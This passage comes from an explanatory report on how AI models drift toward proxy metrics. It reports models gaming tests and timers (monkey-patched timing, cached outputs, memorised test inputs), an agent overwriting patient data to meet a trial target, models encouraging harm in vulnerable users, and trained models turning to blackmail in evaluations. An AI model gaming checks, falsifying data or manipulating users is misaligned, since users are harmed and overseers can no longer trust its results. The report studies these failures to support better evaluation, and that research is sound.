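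The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model's behaviour had been almost entirely acceptable in most of the conversations. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only vulnerable users rewarded harmful replies. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. At that proportion, an auditor who reads 20 random conversations has a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

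Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which often showed no change. Mixing in general safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

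The experiment's weakness is that the researchers instructed its users to reward harm, so the results show what training does with such feedback, not how often people give it. Williams and colleagues admit that their advice conversations were unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, the descriptions of vulnerable users initially hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to identify, but the results held without that hint. Given the 2% result, it also matters less whether the average user is realistic, because a few people who rate harmful replies highly could be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. The GPT-4o update suggests that real feedback can push a model towards such behaviour, though the behaviour it produced was less extreme and less narrowly targeted.

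### Training for sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences that were not told to reward harm. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, gave their thoughts on the messages and chose one. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages. A second method also trained them to predict the audience's thoughts.

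The table gives results for the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, classified messages as containing misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
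| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The campaign messages also used more populist language, and the posts encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell, so winning over an audience does not always reduce accuracy.

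Simulated customers compared the pitches without seeing the product description. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from its source, and the customers could not have known that the model had added it. A real customer would find out whether the case was silicone when it arrived, after the sale had been recorded.

The headline percentages are easy to misread. The 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Its misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.3%, or about four more pitches among the 1,024 test products. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables these figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain was misleading 5.7% more often. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain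 in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

El and Zou tested whether the simulated preferences carried over to people by showing participants pairs of sales messages from the original and trained Llama models. Participants chose the trained model's message in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This supports using simulated customers to measure persuasion in that task, although the participants did not buy anything. El and Zou did not run the same check for votes or social media engagement.

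### Do real users expose cheating sooner?

Cursor accepts that training on live reactions gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argues that the exploitation is easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users will complain because they have work to finish. Jackson and colleagues treat each attempt to exploit the reward as a bug report.

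Some evidence supports using feedback from live users. Meta's version 12 scored well with a reward model but did worse with live users. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's evaluations, but its sycophancy became clear within days of its full release. Cursor's argument also suits programming, because developers can run code at once and feedback on Composer's suggested edits usually arrives within an hour.

Composer's own faults support the argument less well. Both arose during training on real users. Cursor was discarding the examples with invalid tool calls, so users' reactions to them could not correct the model, and it found the needless questions by monitoring the share of edits. Monitoring also works in simulated tasks. Cursor later used automated monitoring to catch Composer 2.5 recovering deleted code from leftover files in artificial coding exercises.

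Real users can also reward a model's faults. People gave 28% more hearts to the version of Meta's chatbot that said goodbye too often, and Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies and counting words. Users likewise seemed happy in OpenAI's live test before release. Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt when a model exploits the reward.

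Live feedback is most useful for faults that users notice quickly and dislike, such as code that crashes. It is poor at catching a security hole that nobody finds for a year, a false booking confirmation, or flattery that a user enjoys. It also exposes a fault only after users have encountered it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation wastes computing time and misleads its developers but doesn't give real people bad advice.

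## Models rewarded for speed and for passing tests

Human ratings are slow to collect, and a model can get high ones by flattering the raters. Developers can avoid both problems by rewarding something a computer can check, such as how long a program takes to run or how many tests it passes. A program can still score well without doing what the developers wanted, because a timer records only the time between two readings and a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to write down.

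### Programs that only looked faster

Much of the evidence on speed comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so developers have asked language models to write them. The usual metric is speedup, the time a standard version takes divided by the time the new kernel takes. The standard version normally comes from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

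In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented a system that used existing language models to write and improve kernels. It claimed speedups as high as 10 to 100 times, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), but its own paper reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on 186 of 250 tasks. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that they got around the evaluation. Sakana AI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had used a memory fault in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and tightened the evaluation.

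*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind a widely used set of kernel tasks, describes a common trick of this kind. The kernel does no work, so it runs very fast, and it can pass because the evaluation code reads its output from memory that may still hold the correct answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task to write a fast kernel. The code o3 wrote searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip to finish. METR counted 6 cheating runs out of 24 on one kernel task.

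Across METR's main set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could see the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast kernel followed the user's intention, it answered no every time. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people who did its tasks, even though they were paid for high scores, but people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

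These cases differ in where the pressure towards speed came from. Sakana AI's system selected for speed as it ran. METR did not use its scores to train o3, and infers that the model had picked up the habit in earlier training, on tasks that resembled the evaluation.

### The comparison can mislead as much as the model

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two corrections to the Stanford tasks eliminate the apparent gains of seven leading models. One correction is to the PyTorch baseline that the kernels are timed against. The standard comparison leaves off a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern chips with negligible loss of accuracy. If PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds with the setting off and 5 with it on, a kernel that takes 6 shows a speedup of 1.7 times in the standard comparison but is slower than what practitioners already use.

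The other correction concerns the test inputs, which had all been numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues added inputs that were three times as large, one hundredth as large, or negative. This exposed a kernel that GPT-5.5 had written for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The original tests had no negative numbers, so the kernel passed by returning its input unchanged, and it recorded a 374-fold speedup. Even in a geometric mean, which dampens extreme values, one such result raises the average of 100 tasks by about 6%.

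With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. The baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the extra inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. Most of the false speedup therefore came from the baseline people had chosen, not from shortcuts by the model. The models can write faster kernels in some conditions. GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on tasks that chain several operations together, in a number format where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default.

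Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which the speed metric leaves out. GPT-5.5's kernels used less peak memory than PyTorch on about two thirds of the problems, but 28% of its correct kernels used more. A fast kernel that needs too much memory may crash in production.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) shows which tricks are common. Its checks rejected 589 kernel submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total.

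| Commonest exploits | What the agent's code does | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result back | 6.4% |
| Monkey patching | Replaces timing functions so that they report shorter times | 3.3% |
| Stream injection | Does the work in a queue that the timer does not watch | 2.5% |
| Cached output | Saves the right answer during the correctness check and replays it when timed | 1.6% |

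In the most common exploit, the model does real work, but less carefully than the task required. This is more like the support desk's stock replies than like tampering with the clock. It may also be the hardest exploit to judge, because lowering precision is an acceptable way to save time when the user has agreed to it.

### When speed is the training reward

*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write kernels by reinforcement learning, explains how a rare trick can take over. The method scores a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces each one according to

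(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, scoring 0, and one copies the PyTorch version and scores 1. The copy gets a value of 2.65, so training reinforces it strongly. If four of the honest attempts had also scored 1, the copy would get only 0.77, the same as each of those four. Training therefore reinforces cheating most when the task is too hard for the model to do honestly.

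When the Kevin developers replaced their 7-billion-parameter model with a more capable one of 32 billion, the new model found a subtler shortcut. It wrote new code for the trivial operations and left the expensive ones, which were worth speeding up, to PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch operators. Much stronger models can find such shortcuts too. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of false solution, including kernels that the program defines but never runs and ones whose results it throws away.

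More optimisation can make the problem worse even without any training. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents repeatedly revised code to raise a score they could see, while the researchers kept a second set of evaluations hidden. After 10 steps, the visible score had improved but the hidden one had not in 26.4% of cases. After 100 steps, this was true in 57.8% of cases. Some of these cases may be legitimate changes that failed to generalise.

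One experiment found the reverse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the code around a language model, such as its search strategy and memory. The resulting agents see one score while they work, but the system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on data the agents never see. It accepted seven rewrites in eight days. On kernel tasks not used to select the rewrites, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent the company's engineers had built.

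Hidden scores could explain this, because a trick that raises only the visible score is not rewarded. But the rewrites also made the agents more capable, which would make cheating less likely for the reason *Kevin* gives. The final agent still cheated in almost a third of cases, so hidden scores protect only partially at best.

### Penalties for long reasoning

Speed can also enter the reward through the length of a model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every step takes time and money. In a simple version, developers subtract a penalty for length:

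reward = (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) − λ × thousands of tokens,

where λ is the price of length. Suppose a model can reason for either 1,000 or 5,000 tokens, and λ is 0.05.

| Question | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | Average reward, short | Average reward, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 70% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
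| Too hard for the model | 0% | 0% | −0.05 | −0.25 |

On easy questions, the penalty cuts token use by 80% and lowers accuracy by one point, a trade most users would accept. On medium questions, it lowers accuracy by 15 points. The model would keep the longer reasoning on medium questions if λ were below 0.0375, so a small change in λ can determine whether the penalty does harm. On questions the model can't answer, the quickest guess earns the highest reward.

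The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes length penalties that depend on how well the model is doing. Some methods adjust λ during training as accuracy changes. Another method rewards brevity only when all of the model's attempts at a question are correct. If the model in the table made eight short attempts, all eight would be correct about 85% of the time on an easy question but only 6% of the time on a medium one. The pressure to be brief would therefore fall mainly on questions where short attempts lose little accuracy.

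These methods can protect accuracy because the reward already includes it, but the reward usually doesn't include honesty or safety. A check for the right answer does not record whether the model flagged a guess or checked whether a request was dangerous, and both take extra tokens. A length penalty could plausibly reduce both behaviours, but the survey treats the problem as a balance between conciseness and accuracy, and evidence on honesty and safety is lacking. A buyer should ask the supplier to measure these two before and after adding the penalty.

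A reward for low latency would work in much the same way, with seconds in place of tokens. It would also penalize useful actions such as running a test or looking up a fact. Faster replies are not necessarily worse. In Cursor's live test of Composer, waits were shorter and more edits remained in the code. But Cursor has not published the full reward, so the test can't show what a latency reward does.

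### Tests in place of working software

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them for passing a test suite. Each test runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The developers want software that works for its users, who will combine its features in ways the tests don't cover.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can diverge from meeting a specification. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check in separate tests that it can join two tables and group results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires the combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

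Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for projects over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

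Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. An agent that honestly builds each feature but connects them incorrectly produces the same kind of gap as one that memorises the answers. The gap is better understood as the amount by which the visible tests overstate the software's quality. A buyer still needs to know that amount, but the two faults need different remedies.

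Bad tests can also leave a model almost no honest way to pass. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more reward hacking on a few problems where the tests did not match the written instructions. Some of these problems had several valid answers, but the test accepted only an arbitrary one, so a model could hardly pass without copying the expected output into its code.

Even sound tests can fail as a reward if the model can find the answer without doing the intended work. In exercises for Composer 2.5, Cursor wanted the model to rebuild deleted features and rewarded it when the tests passed. In one case, the model instead recovered the code by decoding the compiled form of a third-party program. The resulting software may have worked well, but the reward did not measure whether the model had practised rebuilding features itself.

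### One model, three time horizons

Cheating on tests also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

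When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated those runs.

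| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's measured time horizon depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so counting cheating as failure gives a shorter horizon and counting it as success gives a longer one.

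Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model would not have solved the task honestly. Leaving cheating runs out assumes the model cheated on tasks no harder or easier than the rest. In METR's data, leaving them out also removed all the results for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating runs as successes measures the model's ability to get a high score by any means, which matters for security but not for someone who wants working software.

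METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believes, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The high rate of cheating is compatible with *SpecBench*'s finding that stronger models had smaller gaps, because a model can make fewer honest mistakes while cheating more. *SpecBench* counts honest mistakes, which stronger models make less often, while METR counts exploits that look deliberate and may take considerable skill.

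### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Cheating on a coding exercise would matter more if it changed how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misconduct leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking reported this in models trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models later sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Earlier in 2025, *School of Reward Hacks* examined the same question by training models on demonstrations of reward hacking.

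Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a freely available model. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The model's instructions included hints about ways around this, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time.

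The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The researchers combined these results with automated audit scores to produce a single misalignment score.

| Training | Misalignment afterwards |
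|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | Rose as the model learned to cheat, reaching 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs |
| Exploitable tests, with a statement that cheating was acceptable | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Tests with the loopholes closed | No such rise |
| Documents that approve of reward hacking, then exploitable tests | 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs |

The models in the second row faced the same tasks and reward and also learned to cheat, but the cheating did not lead to other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny explain this by an association models already make between reward hacking and bad conduct. On this account, a model that cheats against its developers' wishes becomes more likely to behave badly in other ways, while one that cheats with permission learns only a coding trick.

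Permission doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, which found no measurable benefit in the models tested. They also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after the coding tasks it was more misaligned than the models that had received no permission (p = 0.008, about the lowest possible when comparing four runs with five). A supplier therefore can't reliably predict the effects of later training from what a model says about cheating.

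The experiment's conditions were extreme. Every problem had tests that an honest solution would fail, and the model's instructions described the shortcuts. Ordinary training includes some tasks like these but also many that reward honest work, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread, but not how much it spreads in commercial models.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether the cheating itself persists. It trained two small models with an added sentence inviting them to use a loophole. The models used the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the invitation and almost never without it. This is encouraging if the developer controls the model's instructions, but the model still has the habit, and a user's wording might accidentally trigger it.

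### Agents under a performance target

Businesses often give AI agents a target instead of a training reward. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, December 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which the target conflicts with a rule. A later revision covers newer models.

In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 meet the medical criteria, so an honest agent would miss the target. The model Minimax-M2.7 dismissed the other 25 patients' test results as data entry errors, with no evidence, and overwrote them so that everyone qualified.

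Each scenario comes in two versions. The mandated version tells the agent to achieve the result, while the incentivised version only mentions that a good result is desirable. A panel of AI models judged whether each agent had intentionally broken a rule. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | Violations, incentivised | Violations, mandated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
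| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Nine of the twelve models broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs. A direct order increased violations for some models but not for others, so softening the wording of a target does not reliably prevent them. Newer models were not reliably safer than their predecessors, as the violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five.

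ODCV-Bench shows how models behave when they have a target, but not whether training on metrics made them behave that way, and Li and colleagues explicitly rule out causal claims about training. Both versions of every scenario contain a target, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having one. The range from 0% to 62.8% across models does show that a target doesn't force a model to break rules. The difference must come from how developers built the models, but it could be due to the reward, the safety training or the training examples.

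### Are narrow metrics the root fault?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu attributes recent AI failures to reinforcement learning that relentlessly optimises imperfect metrics, such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. Developers adjust an entire general-purpose model for each new task, which he suspects distorts its behaviour elsewhere in unpredictable ways. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work. He acknowledges that the models are too complex for anyone to know the cause for sure.

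The experiments support part of this. Models trained on exploitable rewards learned to cheat on kernels, and in the Llama experiment the cheating spread well beyond coding. But misalignment did not rise in the models trained with the loopholes closed, even though their reward was also narrow and numerical, and it did not rise much in the models that had permission to cheat. Srikanth and colleagues also selected their agents by a single number, and those agents came to cheat less. A narrow metric therefore seems to cause this kind of damage mainly when a model can exploit it and has reason to treat the exploit as forbidden.

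The evidence for Acemoglu's remedies is also mixed. Run time is a very simple metric, yet models have gamed it in many ways, so "harder to game" matters more than "simpler". *Kevin* confined its models to one field, training them only to write kernels, and they still cheated. One of the developers' remedies was to start from a more capable model. Confinement might still limit the harm, because a model that can only write kernels could not frame a colleague, but none of these experiments tested that.

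One of Acemoglu's own examples suggests that impossible tasks may be a more specific cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of them justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". *Kevin*, *EvilGenie* and the Llama experiment also included impossible or nearly impossible tasks, where cheating was the easiest or only way to score. The number of tasks in a training set that no honest attempt can pass may therefore matter as much as how narrow the metric is, and developers can count those tasks before training starts.

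## Testing a deployed system for proxy drift

To find out whether a deployed system has drifted, a company has to compare it with an alternative on a measure closer to the goal. The system's dashboard shows the proxy metric, which tends to keep improving whether or not the system has drifted. Developers can count impossible tasks before training starts, but that won't reveal drift in a system already in use.

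### The procedure

1. Choose a measure that is closer to the goal than the proxy metric, even if it costs more to collect.
2. Fix the comparison in advance, including the main measure, the largest acceptable loss, the groups to report separately and the end date.
3. Assign users or cases to the old and new systems at random.
4. Keep a holdout after launch, which is a group that stays on the old system so that later outcomes can be compared.
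5. Follow outcomes past the moment when the software records the metric.
6. Repeat the comparison as training continues.

For the support desk, the measure that takes more effort to collect might be whether a closed ticket stays closed for two weeks. Phoning a random sample of customers would be better, because it also reaches people who gave up without complaining. The company could track reopened tickets for the whole test and phone a few hundred customers as a check.

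The second step guards against picking a favourable result afterwards. If a company tests 20 unrelated measures and nothing has changed, about one will still look significant at the 5% level.

Randomising customers is safer than randomising tickets, because someone with a recurring problem could otherwise be served by both systems. The two groups can still affect each other. If the new system passes more hard cases to specialists who serve both groups, customers of the old system wait longer, and the new system looks better than it is.

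A holdout is a poor reference if the old system keeps learning, especially from data that the new one produces. An algorithm can change this way even when nobody is developing it, as *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out in its summary of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Freezing the old model prevents this, but a frozen support model has no information about the latest product release. A company that retrains often therefore also needs a new randomised comparison for each major version.

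### A worked test on the support desk

Suppose 1,000 customers get the old system and another 1,000 get the new one, and each customer has one ticket. A ticket takes staff an average of 10 minutes with the old system and 7 with the new one, whether or not it closes.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 800 (80%) | 880 (88%) |
| Closed tickets that reopen | 80 (10% of closures) | 176 (20% of closures) |
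| Lasting fixes | 720 | 704 |
| Staff hours | 167 | 117 |
| Lasting fixes per hour | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The standard error shows how much a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, would typically vary by chance. With n tickets in each arm of the test, it is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

For closures the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 8-point gain is almost five standard errors and is very unlikely to be chance. For lasting fixes the standard error is 2.0 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point loss. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 2.4, so the test doesn't establish whether lasting fixes fell or held steady.

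To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level (80% power), the company needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

tickets in each arm. That is about 12,600 for the loss in lasting fixes, but only about 330 for the gain in closures. A company that sizes its test to detect a change in the proxy metric can easily miss damage to the goal.

One kind of harm is already clear at 1,000 tickets. The share of all tickets that closed and then reopened rose from 8% to 17.6%, a difference of 9.6 points with a standard error of 1.5. These shares are a fairer comparison than the reopening rates among closed tickets (10% and 20%), because the two systems closed different sets of tickets.

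Whether this is proxy drift depends on the goal the company wrote down. If it wants as many lasting fixes as possible from a fixed number of staff, the new system is about 40% better. If it wants each customer to have the best chance of a lasting fix, the new system may be slightly worse, and the company needs a larger test. If it also wants to avoid telling people that a problem is solved when it isn't, the new system is clearly worse.

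The hourly figure leaves out the work that remains on failed tickets. Suppose a specialist needs another 30 minutes for each ticket that never closed. The new system leaves 80 fewer of those tickets but 96 more reopened ones, so if each reopened ticket needs more than about 56 minutes, the net extra work exceeds the 50 hours saved.

### Results that reverse after the test

Sigerson and colleagues put the typical length of an online experiment at three days to three months, although companies care about results over a quarter or a year. Their experts largely agreed that effects seldom change direction later, but they named changes to content quality as an exception, and proxy drift is often a loss of quality.

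| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality terms, such as those for clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

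In each case, a test lasting a few weeks would have favoured the lower-quality version. The experts think such reversals get too much attention in print because they are more interesting than ordinary results. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, so nobody outside the companies can tell how rare reversals are.

An effect can also keep the same direction but grow too slowly for a trial to show its full size. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test would show only about 29% of the long-term effect.

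### Validating an early signal

A company can't wait two years before every release, so it needs early signals that predict the later outcome. The surrogate-index method, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed for programmes such as job training, combines several early outcomes into one prediction. For the support desk it would work like this:

1. Use old tickets with a long follow-up to estimate the chance that a problem stays solved for 90 days, given early signals such as whether the customer confirmed the fix.
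2. Apply that estimate to every ticket in the new test.
3. Average the estimates in each arm and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose 95% of confirmed fixes and 60% of unconfirmed fixes in the old records lasted 90 days. Customers confirm half of the old system's fixes and 60% of the new one's. The index is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% for the old system and 81% for the new one, a predicted gain of 3.5 percentage points.

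The prediction fails if the new system gets its extra confirmations by pestering people to click "solved". If only 85% of its confirmed fixes last, its true rate is 75%, a loss of 2.5 points. Sigerson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a team notices that activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days and starts sending notifications every 7 days.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing hidden affects both who gets the new system and how they fare, which randomisation ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that once the early signals are known, which system the customer had makes no difference to the later outcome, and pestering breaks this assumption. The third is that early signals predict the later outcome equally well in the old records and in the test.

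Hidden differences between users can break surrogacy too. People with plenty of free time may be more active both this week and next year, which makes early activity look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can lead to the "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

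A Californian job-training experiment from the 1980s allows a long-term check because it assigned people at random and has nine years of records on them. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), extending the average effect of the first eight years gave the wrong answer for employment in the final year. A surrogate index came closer as the researchers added more years of data and more kinds of record, such as earnings and welfare payments. But they used up to eight of the nine years, so the result doesn't show that a few early months would have been enough.

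*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting that outcome would have been right equally often. The 63-day outcome was also a daily average that included the first 14 days, which made agreement more likely.

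Of the changes Netflix tested that the early prediction favoured, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none had a significant harm. The prediction missed 35% of the changes with a significant benefit. These results support using early signals to decide whether to launch similar changes, but they don't show that early signals can detect a loss that takes a year to appear.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments. Even a few are useful if they test the same kind of change, since a surrogate that works for notifications may fail for ranking. The company can then check which launch decisions the surrogate would have led to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this for a new proxy metric using 123 past tests, and adopted the metric after it did better than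 the old one.

Comparing early and late effects across experiments can mislead. If one arm happens to get more enthusiastic users, its early and late figures will both be high, so the two effects can appear related even when none of the tested changes had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

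### Pinterest's misleading signals

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for browsing and saving images, searched its logs for early signs that an occasional user would become a regular one. Of the people who were active on no more than one day in each of two consecutive weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

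The researchers measured each behaviour in two ways. One ranked the day's activity against the user's own history. The other divided the activity by the number of Pins the user saw that day, then subtracted the user's usual rate. The table shows whether each measure was associated with a higher or lower chance of becoming a regular user.

| Behaviour | Ranked against the user's history | Adjusted for Pins seen |
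|---|---|---|
| Clicking on Pins | Higher | Lower |
| Light engagement with many topics | Higher | Lower |
| Using more parts of the site | Higher | Lower |
| Saving Pins | Higher | Higher |
| Exploring related Pins | Higher | Higher |
| Deep engagement with varied topics | Higher | Higher |

The sign can change, for example, when someone who usually clicks 10 of 100 Pins clicks 24 of 300 one day. The number of clicks more than doubles, but the rate falls from 10% to 8%. The extra clicks may come only from a longer visit, so a ranker trained to get more clicks could miss what brings people back.

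These are correlations, and they describe only users with low engagement. If seeing more Pins itself makes people return, dividing by the number of Pins can also make clicks look harmful when they are merely irrelevant. The evidence for saves and deep exploration is stronger because their correlations remained positive after the same division.

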